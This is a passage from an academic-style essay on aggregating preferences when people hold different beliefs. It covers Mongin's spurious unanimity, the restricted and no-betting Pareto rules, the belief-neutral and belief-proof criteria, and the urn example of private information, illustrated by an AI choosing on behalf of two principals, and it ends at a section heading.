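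These examples show that a preference is not a conclusive reason, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that it is no reason at all. If Ada and Ben both want a red barn, their AI seems to have some reason to paint it red. If agreement has even a little weight of its own, it can decide the matter when people's other reasons cancel out. Mongin could answer that the AI's reason is the pleasure the red barn will give them, since he accepts that satisfying people's tastes contributes to their welfare. On that view the bridge is different, because at least one camp won't get what it wanted the bridge for. This answer is reasonable, but it defends a principle about welfare and leaves little of the Pareto principle, even in the barn case.

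The last premise makes the observer passive. A real organisation could commission its own forecast of trade and migration across the bridge, and might then approve the project on that basis. Mongin concludes only that the agreement alone isn't enough to decide the question.

He also claims that an observer who approves must have sided with one camp's reasons. An example from Mongin and Pivato shows that this isn't true of every spurious agreement. Person A thinks state 1 has a 60% chance, and person B thinks it has a 40% chance. A project gives A a utility of 20 in state 1 and −10 in state 2, and it gives B the reverse. Doing nothing gives both of them 0. Each values the project at 8 but is counting on a different state, so Mongin and Pivato class the agreement as spurious. But if both thought the states equally likely, each would still value the project at 5. Both would want it under any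 shared probability for state 1 between one third and two thirds, and the total utility is 10 in either state. An observer could therefore approve the project without adopting either person's beliefs, which isn't possible with the duel. An agreement based on conflicting reasons lacks authority, but the option may still be a good one.

### Whether beliefs can be wrong

Many economists who accept Mongin's diagnosis rely on the simpler idea that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be mistaken. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) apply this idea to trade in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*. Trade between people with different tastes is widely accepted as desirable, but trade between people with incompatible beliefs may be a sign that somebody is mistaken. In an article about this work, the Global Network for Advanced Management (2015) writes that someone who swaps an apple for a banana will probably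 never regret it, while someone who sells an option on a financial asset may well regret the sale.

The duel involves a conflict of tastes as well as beliefs. Another example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler involves only a conflict of beliefs. Mary prefers coffee to tea and chooses the first of two cups because she thinks it holds the coffee. Everyone else is convinced that the first cup holds the tea and the second holds the coffee, but nobody else cares which one she drinks. Strong Pareto then requires society to prefer that she take the first cup, although everyone except Mary thinks this will give her the drink she likes less.

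The asymmetry between beliefs and tastes is less clear when the people are advisers. An expert who tells an insurer how much to care about a loss is estimating the insurer's utility, and that estimate can be wrong.

Someone who takes a purely subjective view of probability can reject the asymmetry. Savage's axioms require a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but they don't single out one set as correct. On this view, no one's prior (the probabilities they hold before seeing evidence) is wrong. A duellist who gave himself a 90% chance of winning and lost made no error, because he allowed for a 10% chance of losing. We can say only that no single belief supports both men's choices. That is still a problem for an observer who must act on one belief, but the argument then depends on how the observer ought to choose, and Mongin wanted to avoid that dependence.

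The subjective reply is weaker when we consider many duels. In a hundred duels between men with these utilities, 200 men each give themselves more than a 5/6 chance, so their expected victories add up to more than 166, when there can be at most 100. No individual has to admit a mistake, but an observer who knows nothing about who shoots better can tell that the men are overconfident as a group. This doesn't help much with the bridge, because the disputed forecast concerns a single event and the camps have no record of similar forecasts to compare.

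### Conflicting reasons without conflicting beliefs

Mongin's own argument concerns reasons in general, so he also applied it to a case with no uncertainty. Everyone now knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" welcome the end of the old ways but regret the comfort, because they expect better-off people to demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" welcome the comfort but regret losing the old ways. If each group values the effect it likes at 3 and the effect it dislikes at −1, both value the bridge at 2 and support it. Mongin still thinks the observer should judge for itself whether the two effects are good before endorsing the groups' shared preference.

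This is harder to accept. Nobody is mistaken, and both groups will get exactly what they expect. Part of our unease may come from the cynics' wish to keep the poor out of politics. That motive is absent when a couple chooses a remote house with a large garden. One loves the quiet and dislikes gardening, and the other loves gardening and dislikes the isolation, but both prefer the house to their flat. Their reasons conflict in the same way, yet it would be odd to doubt that they should move. Conflicting reasons seem to undermine an agreement mainly when they include conflicting beliefs about the facts.

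Even then, we have to decide what counts as a reason. If we describe reasons very generally, both camps support the bridge because they want what is best for their country, and their agreement is genuine. If we describe them very precisely, no agreement is genuine, because no two people have exactly the same probabilities. Mongin compares people's reasons by their probabilities and utilities. He considers a rule under which unanimity binds the observer only if people also agree about which events are more likely and which outcomes are better. Under this rule, someone who is 51% sure of an event has the same reason as someone who is 99% sure. Mongin rejects the rule because it fails when people have private information.

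Savage's theorem shows only that people choose *as if* they had certain probabilities and utilities. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) states the further assumption that these are also the person's own rationale for her preferences. Without it, an observer can find a factual dispute where there is none. Suppose Ben bets as if a dry summer had a two-thirds chance. He may believe this, or he may think wet and dry summers are equally likely but value the prize twice as much in a dry one, when animal feed is expensive. In the second case, he and Ada don't disagree about the weather if she also thinks the chances are even.

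People with the same beliefs can even agree for opposite reasons if those beliefs are imprecise. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which two politicians accept the same set of possible probabilities. Each can conclude that one policy is not better than another by relying on a different probability from the set.

### Whether consent is enough

The obvious defence of the duel is that both men want it. They are adults, each knows that the other disagrees about the odds, and it isn't clear why anyone else's opinion should matter. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that the Pareto principle can't be a reason for society to prefer that the men fight. They don't argue that the duel should be stopped, and they allow that a liberal society might have no preference about it.

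Permitting something is different from judging it to be better. In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) thinks the Pareto principle confuses the two, and he rejects it as a hybrid of two more sensible principles. One is a democratic principle that links what people prefer to what should come about. The other links what is good for individuals to what is good overall. The democratic principle may support letting the two men fight, but the principle about good does not support the claim that the duel is better, since one of them will die.

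Consent is most persuasive when people understand why they disagree, bear the costs themselves and need only to be left alone. The bridge is different because the organisation has to pay for it, and so needs its own reason to support it. The camps also may not know each other's reasons. Someone who loves the old way of life might reconsider if she learned that her neighbours support the bridge because they expect it to destroy that way of life.

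Ignoring consent has drawbacks too. Qu proposes a version of the Pareto principle that accounts for whether beliefs are consistent, and says it can justify "benevolent paternalism" towards traders with different beliefs. Such paternalism could apply widely. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, point out that economists routinely use the *ex ante* Pareto principle to evaluate institutions such as financial markets, where people often trade because they disagree. Mongin's argument weakens the claim that such trades are good because both sides want them. But a regulator may forecast no better than the traders, so it doesn't follow that the regulator should ban the trades.

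### Unanimity about outcomes only

Some welfare economists avoid the problem by applying the Pareto principle only to outcomes. Mongin calls them the *ex post* school and cites Peter Hammond as an example. They think the observer should derive a utility function from people's utilities for outcomes, then calculate expected utility using the observer's own probabilities. The observer still has to choose before the uncertainty is resolved.

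In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) defends this approach by arguing that democratic principles may require a society to base its choices on what people want without requiring it to base them on what people believe. In the duel, with equal weights, the total is −4 whoever wins, so the observer prefers no duel whatever the odds. The approach gives no answer about the bridge until the observer has a forecast, and Mongin complains that the school says little about where the forecast should come from.

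Broome had defended the *ex post* approach, but he came to think it faced a powerful objection. The approach assumes that we can separate outcomes, which people value directly, from prospects, whose value depends on what might happen next. Broome uses one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. How much someone values the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on how likely she is to drown. Every outcome is itself an uncertain prospect, so people's "tastes" for outcomes already depend on their beliefs.

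In the duel, the observer's choice depends on how finely the observer describes the outcomes, even though the men's preferences stay the same. If the observer treats "a duel takes place" as a single outcome, each man values it at 0.4, and the *ex post* principle requires the observer to favour the duel. If the observer distinguishes the two possible winners, the total is −4 and the observer favours no duel. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, show that a group's choice may keep reversing in this way as its members analyse the same situation in more detail. According to *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, every Pareto-optimal rule for *ex post* aggregation is unstable.

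Broome didn't consider his objection conclusive. He suggested that complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes, because a description that includes everything leaves nothing to be uncertain about. He also accepted that in practical decisions we can often draw a workable line between outcomes and prospects. But nobody can tell an AI how much they value every possible world. Ada can tell it how much she values a full bean crop, but her answer will depend on the price she expects for beans. An AI that replaces her weather forecast with its own will still rely on her price forecast.

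## Unanimity rules that require shared beliefs

Ada and Ben disagree about the weather, but both accept that a well-made spinner has a 25% chance of landing on red. If they both prefer one gamble on the spinner to another, their conflicting forecasts can't explain their agreement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore proposed a weaker Pareto principle that applies only when people agree about the probabilities that matter to the choice. Later proposals let people disagree about the probabilities, as long as a single set of probabilities could justify the choice to all of them.

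### The restricted Pareto rule

An event is *agreed* if everyone gives it the same probability. In the 2004 version of their paper, Gilboa and colleagues call an act a *lottery* if everyone agrees on how likely it is to produce each outcome. Their restricted Pareto rule applies Pareto indifference only to lotteries, so if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too.

People can also agree on the probability of events that don't involve spinners. If Ada and Ben both put the chance of a May frost at 10%, an act whose outcome depends only on the frost is a lottery, even if they disagree about the chance of rain. The duel isn't a lottery, because each man expects to win, so the rule gives the group no reason to favour it.

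The theorem assumes that each person and the group maximise subjective expected utility and that nobody is indifferent among all outcomes. It also assumes that beliefs are *nonatomic*, which means that any event with a positive probability divides into smaller events that also have positive probabilities. (There are two further technical conditions, that beliefs are countably additive and utilities bounded.) The restricted Pareto rule then holds exactly when both of these are true:

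- The group's belief is an affine combination of individual beliefs, p₀ = v₁p₁ + … + vₙpₙ, with weights that add up to one.
- The group's taste is a linear combination of individual tastes, u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, up to a constant.

The part about tastes is Harsanyi's theorem again. The part about beliefs is more surprising, because the rule applies only where people agree about probabilities, yet it restricts the group's probabilities for events they disagree about.

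### Why agreed events settle the disputed ones

The proof uses Lyapunov's theorem, a result in measure theory. Each event has a list of the probabilities that people give it. If Ada thinks an event is 70% likely and Ben thinks it is 40% likely, its list is (0.7, 0.4). Lyapunov's theorem implies that when beliefs are nonatomic, every point on the line segment between two such lists is the list of some event. The impossible event has the list (0, 0) and the certain event has (1, 1), so some event H has the list (½, ½).

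Suppose the group prefers outcome x to outcome y. One act gives x if H happens and y if it doesn't, and another act swaps them. Ada and Ben both see an even chance of x or y under either act, so both are indifferent between the acts, whatever their tastes. Both acts are lotteries, so the unanimity rule applies and the group must be indifferent too. But it would prefer the first act if it thought H more likely than not, and the second if it thought H less likely. The group must therefore give H a probability of one half.

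It follows that two events with the same list must have the same group probability. Suppose E and F both have the list (0.7, 0.4), but the group gives E a probability of 0.5 and F a probability of 0.6. Then not-F, the event that F doesn't happen, has the list (0.3, 0.6) and a group probability of 0.4. If we add the group's probability to each list as a third entry, Lyapunov's theorem guarantees an event whose list is halfway between those of E and not-F. Ada and Ben both give this event a probability of one half, but the group gives it 0.45, which contradicts the result of the swapping argument.

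The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the event's list. Moving halfway from one list to another also moves the group's probability halfway, so the dependence is linear. Since the group's probability is 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the certain one, it must be a weighted sum of the entries in the list, with weights that add up to one.

For tastes, we use Lyapunov's theorem again to divide the states into events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. We can choose any probabilities, such as 20%, 30% and 50%, so every lottery has a matching act. The group also agrees on these probabilities, because its weights on individual beliefs add up to one. On these acts, the restricted rule is ordinary Pareto indifference with shared probabilities, so Harsanyi's theorem implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

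The converse also holds. If the group's belief and taste have the form in the theorem, then the group's expected utility for any lottery is the weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities. So if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too.

### An example with rainfall

Let s measure the summer's rainfall on a scale from 0 (driest) to 1 (wettest). Ada's belief has density 2s, so she thinks wetter summers are more likely, while Ben's has density 2 − 2s, so he thinks drier ones are. The probability that s lies between a and b is the area under the density over that range, which is b² − a² for Ada and 2(b − a) − (b² − a²) for Ben.

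Ada thinks the rainfall is 75% likely to be above ½, while Ben thinks this is 25% likely. But both give the range from ¼ to ¾ a probability of ½ (9/16 − 1/16 for Ada and 1 − ½ for Ben), and so does any average of their beliefs.

Suppose their AI instead uses the density 3s², which gives the range from a to b a probability of b³ − a³. The range from ¼ to ¾ then has probability 27/64 − 1/64 = 13/32, or about 41%. Suppose the AI also values a delivery of bean seed more than one of barley seed. One merchant will send beans if the rainfall is in the middle range and barley otherwise, and another offers the reverse. Ada and Ben are indifferent between the two offers. The AI prefers the second because it assigns that offer a 59% chance of delivering beans. It therefore breaks the restricted rule.

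Ada and Ben agree on an event's probability exactly when the average rainfall within it is ½, and the probability they give it is then its length. The rule requires the group to give each such event the same probability. The densities it allows are therefore the straight lines, which are the weighted averages of Ada's density and Ben's. One of these is the flat density, which treats all levels of rainfall as equally likely, although neither person holds it.

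The AI may have chosen 3s² because it has better weather data than Ada or Ben. The restricted rule still excludes this belief, because it requires the group's belief to come from its members' beliefs. To use its data without breaking the rule, the AI would have to show them the data and let them revise their forecasts.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows any weights, so the AI could take its belief only from Ada and its taste only from Ben, or take both from Ada and ignore Ben. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't exclude dictatorship. They had worried that a ruling party might cite the impossibility theorem as an excuse for ignoring minorities. Their theorem removes that excuse by showing that a group can combine everyone's views, but a party that gives the minority no weight still satisfies the rule.

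Weights can even be negative. Suppose Ada and Ben disagree less, with densities ½ + s and 1½ − s. Ada now thinks there is a 62.5% chance that the rainfall will be above ½, and Ben thinks there is a 37.5% chance. With a weight of 1.5 on Ada's belief and −0.5 on Ben's, the group's density is 2s, which gives a 75% chance. The group is more confident of a wet summer than either of its members. Ada, Ben and the group all give a 70% chance to rainfall between 0.15 and 0.85. Ada and Ben therefore both think rainfall in that range is more likely than rainfall above ½, but the group ranks the two the other way round.

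Pivato and Tchouante prevent this by also requiring the group to follow unanimous preferences between acts that have the same two possible outcomes, when everyone ranks those outcomes the same way. People who prefer the same act in such a case agree that it is more likely to produce the better outcome. The condition makes the group's belief an average of individual beliefs with no negative weights, and it does not restrict the group's tastes.

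Equal weights are easier to justify for beliefs than for tastes, because everyone's probabilities are already on the same scale, while utilities have no common unit. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives equal weights for both by seeking one method that works for every possible set of people. Under the restricted rule alone, the weight on Ada's forecast could change because Ben changed his mind about barley. Brandl strengthens the rule so that each person's weight depends only on her own preferences. He adds several conditions, including symmetry between people, and shows that only one method satisfies them all. It takes the simple average of people's beliefs and adds up their utilities, after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1. A drawback of symmetry is that Ada's forecast counts no more than Ben's even if she is a meteorologist.

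The theorem also needs many events whose probabilities everyone agrees on, and small models don't have them. If the only states are a wet summer and a dry one, and Ada thinks a wet summer is 60% likely while Ben thinks it is 30% likely, they agree only on the probabilities of the impossible event and the certain one. The only lotteries are then acts that give the same outcome whatever the weather, so the rule doesn't constrain the group's forecast.

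If we add a finely divided spinner that everyone trusts, the theorem applies again and fixes the form of the group's taste, but it still doesn't restrict the forecast. Any number is an affine combination of 0.6 and 0.3. For example, 2.3 × 0.6 − 1.3 × 0.3 = 0.99, so the AI could think a wet summer 99% likely without breaking the rule. The same is true whenever there are as many people with affinely independent beliefs as there are kinds of weather. Restricting the forecast in small worlds therefore requires the extra condition that rules out negative weights.

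Applying the rule requires knowing people's beliefs exactly. If Ada's density were slightly steeper than 2s, she would no longer give the middle range a probability of one half, and the rule would apply to different acts. Pivato and Tchouante avoid this requirement by using events to which people with very different beliefs assign almost the same probability. If Ada and Ben have the densities 2s and 2 − 2s, the event that the first decimal digit of the rainfall is even has a probability of 45% for Ada and 55% for Ben. For the third digit, the probabilities are 49.95% and 50.05%. For later digits, the probability approaches one half for anyone with a continuous density, so the AI needn't know which density each person has.

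Their Pareto condition concerns people's settled preferences along such sequences of acts. It makes the group's taste a weighted sum of individual tastes, with no negative weights, and places no restriction on the group's belief. Nobody bets on the ninth digit of the rainfall, but the condition uses these acts only to determine how to combine tastes.

This separation also answers an objection that Pivato and Tchouante make to the 2004 theorem. They see no reason why one theorem should settle both how much each person's interests count, which is an ethical question, and how to combine forecasts, which is a question about evidence. Different ways of combining forecasts also suit different situations. I find the objection especially persuasive for an AI, since whoever sets its ethical weights may not know how to combine weather forecasts.

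### No-betting Pareto

The restricted rule does not apply to most of the agreements that people reach in practice, because they rarely assign exactly the same probabilities. The 2014 paper by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler gives the example of Agnes, a computer scientist with an idea for a start-up. The company will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial investment of $1 million if it fails. Agnes thinks it is 90% likely to succeed but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, thinks it is only 30% likely to succeed, but he is willing to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. By his estimate, his expected profit is 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million.

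Agnes and Barry disagree about the odds, so the deal isn't a lottery and the restricted rule doesn't cover it. But both would still want the deal if they agreed on any chance of success above one in six. Agnes risks nothing, so she gains if there is any chance of success, and Barry gains if the chance is above one in six.

*No-betting Pareto* generalises this. Call a person *involved* in a change if there is at least one state in which she isn't indifferent to it. One act no-betting-Pareto dominates another if it meets two conditions:

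1. Everyone involved prefers it, given their own beliefs.
2. There is a single belief under which everyone involved would prefer it.

Nobody has to hold the belief in the second condition.

A bet on the price of oil fails the test. Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann gets both dollars if it does, and Bill gets both if it doesn't. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds and Bill thinks it is one third, so each expects to end up with $1.33 and wants the bet. But under a shared probability p, Ann expects to gain only if p is above one half and Bill only if it is below, so no value of p works for both.

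The arithmetic would be the same if Ann and Bill were trading fruit. If Ann valued an apple at 2/3 and a banana at 1/3, Bill valued them the other way round, and each started with one of each, Ann would swap her banana for Bill's apple, and each would again go from 1 to 1.33. That trade passes because it doesn't depend on beliefs.

If people are risk-neutral or risk-averse and start with amounts of money that don't depend on the state, no bet can pass the test. Under a shared belief, each person would accept a bet only if it raised the amount she expected to have. But a bet only moves money from one person to another, so it can't raise the expected total, and therefore can't raise everyone's expected amount.

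Insurance can satisfy a unanimity rule that requires shared beliefs. Suppose Ada earns 8 in a wet summer and 2 in a dry one, Ben earns 2 and 8, and both dislike risk. They could swap income so that Ada gets 6 and 4 while Ben gets 4 and 6. A shared belief that wet and dry summers are equally likely would justify this swap, because each would expect the same average income with less risk. A swap that gives Ada 9 and 1 and Ben 1 and 9 fails, because it makes both incomes riskier and there is no shared belief under which both would expect a higher average.

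An observer can apply the second condition without knowing what anyone believes. The 2014 paper proves that a justifying belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people involved, the weighted total of their utilities goes up in at least one state. If everyone's utility goes up on average under some shared belief, then so does every weighted total, and each total must therefore go up in at least one state. The proof of the converse uses the minimax theorem for two-player games. The duel fails the condition because the equally weighted total goes down whoever wins.

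In Raiffa's example, Alice prefers the railway only if the chance of state 1 is below one quarter, and Bob prefers it only if the chance is above one half. No shared probability would lead both to prefer the railway, so it fails the test, and an AI can build the road instead without violating no-betting Pareto. Mongin and Pivato's project passes, even though each person counts on a different state, because both would also want it under some shared beliefs. The test therefore approves some agreements that rest on conflicting reasons.

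No-betting Pareto doesn't solve the original aggregation problem, however. If a choice involves only one person, her own belief always meets the second condition. Mary's choice of the cup that she alone thinks holds coffee therefore passes the test, although everyone else expects tea. A group that always followed the test would have to use Mary's probabilities when only Mary cared about the prize and Ben's when only Ben did, so it couldn't have a single belief if their probabilities differed. The 2014 paper avoids this problem because it doesn't try to give society a complete ranking. It uses the restricted rule for decisions that a country must make as a whole, such as whether to build nuclear power plants, and no-betting Pareto for judging trades between people. An AI that must choose one policy for its principals is in the country's position.

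### The pillow bet

No-betting Pareto doesn't have to rank a bet above doing nothing, but it can't rank the bet below doing nothing, because the people involved prefer the bet. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a criterion that can rank the bet lower. Their main example is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow's filling is natural. Joe thinks there is a 90% chance it is, and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. The loser will pay the winner $100. They can settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, which destroys it, and the winner will pay $50 for a new one.

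Each expects to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, so both want to bet. But whoever wins, together they will lose $50.

Brunnermeier and colleagues consider an observer who is sure that somebody's beliefs are distorted but doesn't know whose. The observer treats every weighted average of people's beliefs as reasonable and asks whether a conclusion holds under all of them. There are two versions of the criterion:

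- Given fixed weights on people's utilities, one option is *belief-neutral superior* to another if the expected total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. With equal weights, not betting is superior, because the total is $50 higher whatever the pillow contains.
- Without fixed weights, an option is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may be different for each belief.

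The pillow bet is also inefficient in this sense. Under Joe's belief, the bet transfers an average of $80 from Bob to Joe and destroys a pillow. If Bob instead gave Joe $80 and they kept the pillow, both would do better under that belief, since Joe would gain $80 instead of $35 and Bob would lose $80 instead of $85. Under Bob's belief, both would do better if Joe gave Bob $80 instead of betting, and for each belief in between, some smaller payment would make both better off.

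The criterion doesn't always rank the options. In a variation, Bob thinks there is a 90% chance that the pillow contains something poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow is worth $100. The bet costs the pair $50 if Joe is right and earns them $100 if Bob is right. The expected total is −$35 under Joe's belief and $85 under Bob's, so neither option is better under both beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the observer not to intervene in such cases.

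### Paternalism

Joe and Bob are adults who want to bet, and it is fair to ask why anyone should rank the bet below an option that neither of them wants. This objection is weaker against no-betting Pareto, because a trade that fails its test only loses one argument in its favour. However, proponents of no-betting Pareto suggest that before a very large financial trade, a regulator could ask the parties to produce one belief under which none of them would lose. They think the case for this is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. That seems right, since two fund managers can't consent on behalf of the savers whose pensions they are betting.

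Brunnermeier and colleagues call their approach a collective form of paternalism. It doesn't apply to individuals on their own, such as someone who puts most of her savings into one company's shares. The observer also needs evidence that beliefs are distorted. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite people who invest heavily in their own employer and tend to lose money by it. These people aren't insuring themselves, because the investment adds to their existing risk, and they don't seem to have inside knowledge, because they lose. The observer could ask Joe and Bob whether they were betting for fun, and if they were, the entertainment might be worth the loss of the pillow.

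Another of their replies appeals to a principle that many opponents of paternalism accept, that people may do as they like unless they harm others. Joe expects the bet to gain him $35 and cost Bob $85, and Bob expects the reverse, so each man believes he is harming the other by more than he gains. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the supposed victim has agreed to the bet and expects to win it. One of the three economists objects to calling this an externality, the usual term for a cost that someone imposes on others.

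The reply also shows that the criterion can be useful without overruling anyone. An AI working for both men could tell them that they will lose $50 in total whoever is right, and then cut the pillow open if they still wanted it to.

### Which beliefs count as reasonable

Each of these tests requires someone to choose a set of admissible beliefs. No-betting Pareto admits every possible belief. Its proponents argue that once we know somebody is wrong, we can't rule out that everybody is. They give the example of Abigail and Bart, who can each keep 2 or invest in a joint project. The project pays Abigail 3 and Bart nothing in state 1, Bart 3 and Abigail nothing in state 2, and both 4 in state 3. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both invest. The project passes the test because both would also invest if they thought the three states equally likely. Yet any shared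 belief under which both would invest must give some probability to state 3, which both consider impossible.

This makes the test easy to abuse, because any bet would pass if we added a state in which it brings everyone eternal bliss. The 2014 paper acknowledges the problem and says that the states in its definition must be chosen with care. The belief-neutral criterion avoids the problem, because a state that everyone rules out has zero probability under any average of their beliefs. However, the criterion can't detect a mistake that everyone shares.

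Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, proposes a test between the two. As with no-betting Pareto, everyone must want the change and some shared belief must justify it, but that belief must also match any probabilities on which people already agree. In Qu's version of the pillow bet, Alice and Bob agree there is a 10% chance that the filling is goose down, in which case they resell the pillow at a profit of $30 each. Otherwise they have to cut it open, and one loses $100 while the other gains $10. They disagree about which of the two ordinary fillings is more likely, and each expects to gain $1. The bet passes the no-betting test because a shared belief that goose down is 70% likely could make it attractive to both. It fails Qu's test because any shared belief must keep goose down at 10%. Their combined expected gain is then 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 90 = −$75, so at least one of them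 would expect to lose.

Billot and Qu (2020), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, return to the problem of ranking all options for a group. Their *belief-proof* Pareto condition limits unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They prove that this condition is equivalent to averaging beliefs and tastes separately, with no negative weights. The result holds both in Savage's framework and in the Anscombe–Aumann framework of the finite proof above, where there were too few agreed events for the restricted rule to work.

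One such condition treats each person's belief as reasonable and applies only when an option is better for everyone's taste under everyone's belief. Averaging beliefs and tastes separately satisfies this condition because it combines every belief with every taste, including pairings that nobody holds. If all the pairings favour an option, so does the average. In the duel, a man with his own taste but his opponent's belief values the fight at 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.4, so the pairings don't all favour it.

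The table compares the four rules on the start-up deal and the original pillow bet. The entries for the belief-neutral criterion use equal weights, and those for the belief-proof condition assume that each person's own belief is reasonable.

| Rule | What it requires | Start-up deal | Pillow bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Pareto | Everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
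| No-betting Pareto | Everyone wants the change, and one shared belief could justify it | Deal is better | No ranking |
| Belief-neutral | The expected total is higher under every average of people's beliefs | Deal is better | Not betting is better |
| Belief-proof | Everyone's taste favours the change under everyone's belief | Deal is better | Doesn't apply |

Where a rule doesn't apply, a group that averages beliefs and tastes still ranks the options. With equal weights on tastes, it would approve the start-up and reject the pillow bet, whichever average of the two people's beliefs it uses.

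The choice of admissible beliefs matters less when the loss is the same in every state. The pillow bet costs the pair $50 under any belief, so nobody has to decide whose belief is reasonable. The choice matters a great deal in the poisoned version, where an observer who dismissed Bob's belief as absurd would reject the bet and one who dismissed Joe's would approve it. Brunnermeier and colleagues let the observer add or remove beliefs based on prior knowledge. This is sensible when the observer has such knowledge, but it also lets an observer with strong opinions reach the conclusion they already favoured.

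People could reach a shared belief themselves by talking. Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, model a discussion in which each person repeatedly replaces her belief with a weighted average of everyone's, with weights that reflect how much she trusts them. Suppose Ada trusts herself and Ben equally, while Ben gives himself three quarters of the weight and Ada one quarter. Over many rounds, their beliefs converge to an average that gives one third of the weight to Ada's original belief and two thirds to Ben's. If Ada initially thought an event 25% likely and Ben thought it 75% likely, they would end up at about 58%. No outsider has to decide which beliefs are reasonable, but the more stubborn person has more influence, whether or not he knows more.

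Qu respects the probabilities that people already share because the usual case for paternalism starts from conflicting beliefs, and there is much less reason to interfere where beliefs don't conflict. The restricted rule relies on the same reasoning, which is convincing when people have the same evidence, as with the spinner. But two people can also arrive at the same probability from different evidence.

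## When agreement hides private information

Ada and Ben know that 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Ada draws a ball, looks at it privately and puts it back, and then Ben does the same. An observer who saw neither ball wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn was even (zero or two). Mongin used this example, with an unspecified small share of white balls, to show that unanimity can mislead an observer even when people agree about the probabilities.

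If Ada drew a white ball, the total is even only if Ben also drew white, so she thinks an even total is 10% likely. If she drew a black ball, the total is even only if Ben also drew black, so she thinks one is 90% likely. The same goes for Ben, so each person's report reveals the colour of the ball they drew. If both report 10%, both balls were white, and the total is certainly even, although Ada and Ben each think it is probably odd.

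Linear pooling can't reach this conclusion, because every weighted average of 10% and 10% is 10%. The table gives the equally weighted average for each pair of reports.

| Reports that the total is even | Balls drawn | How often this happens | Linear pooling | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | Both white | 1% | 10% | Certainly even |
| 10% and 90% | One of each | 18% | 50% | Certainly odd |
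| 90% and 90% | Both black | 81% | 90% | Certainly even |

When both balls are black, pooling only makes the observer less sure than she could be, but when both are white, it makes her confident of something false.

### From probabilities to preferences

The urn concerns forecasts, while the Pareto principle concerns preferences, so one might hope that a suitably cautious version of the principle would survive. The version that Mongin considered and rejected also requires people to agree about which events are more likely and which outcomes are better. He rejected it because of a lemma that brings the urn back in:

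1. Take two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, such as a sack of seed and nothing. By the cautious principle, the observer must also prefer the sack.
2. Offer a choice between two bets, one that gives Ada and Ben a sack each if the total is odd and one that gives them a sack each if it is even. If both drew white, each values the first bet at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. They agree about the outcomes and about which event is more likely, so the observer must prefer the bet on odd.
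3. An observer who maximises expected utility and prefers the sack to nothing will choose the bet on odd only if she thinks odd is more likely.

The same steps work for any event, so the observer has to adopt every judgement of this kind that people share. The lemma assumes that everyone ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way and that the observer maximises expected utility. Dropping the second assumption doesn't solve the problem, because the observer might then have no view about the urn, but the principle would still make her choose the bet that is certain to lose.

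### What changes when people hear each other

Suppose Ada and Ben hear each other's reports. Ada has drawn white, and she infers from Ben's 10% that he has too, so she raises her probability to 100%. Ben does the same. Both now report 100%, and the observer can safely agree with them.

One exchange is enough in the urn example, but other cases take more. In a standard example, one of nine cards numbered 1 to 9 lies face down. Ada learns whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Ben learns whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or equal to 9. The card is a 1, and they want to know whether it is either a 3 or a 4.

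Ada has three possible cards left and reports one third. Ben has four left, two of which count, and reports one half. Ada reports one third again. If she had been told 4–6, Ben's report would have shown her that the card was a 4, and she would now be certain. Ben can therefore rule out the 4, and he moves to one third too.

Such exchanges end when the two people's current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, meaning that each person knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann proved in 1976 that if the two started with the same prior, those probabilities are then equal. Mongin conjectures that after any fixed number of exchanges, unanimous reports could still mislead the observer in some cases, and that only an unlimited exchange makes it safe to follow them.

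Even then, people may not have used all their evidence. If half the balls in the urn were white, Ada and Ben would each report 50% whatever they drew. Hearing each other's reports would change neither's mind, but showing each other the balls would settle the question.

The theorem also assumes a shared prior. If Ada and Ben started with the same prior, both update correctly, and their forecasts of a wet summer are common knowledge, they can't still disagree. So if they do disagree, they probably started from different priors, and private information isn't the whole explanation. Talking can remove disagreement caused by private information, so that Harsanyi's theorem applies again, but it may not remove disagreement caused by different priors.

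### Complementary ignorance

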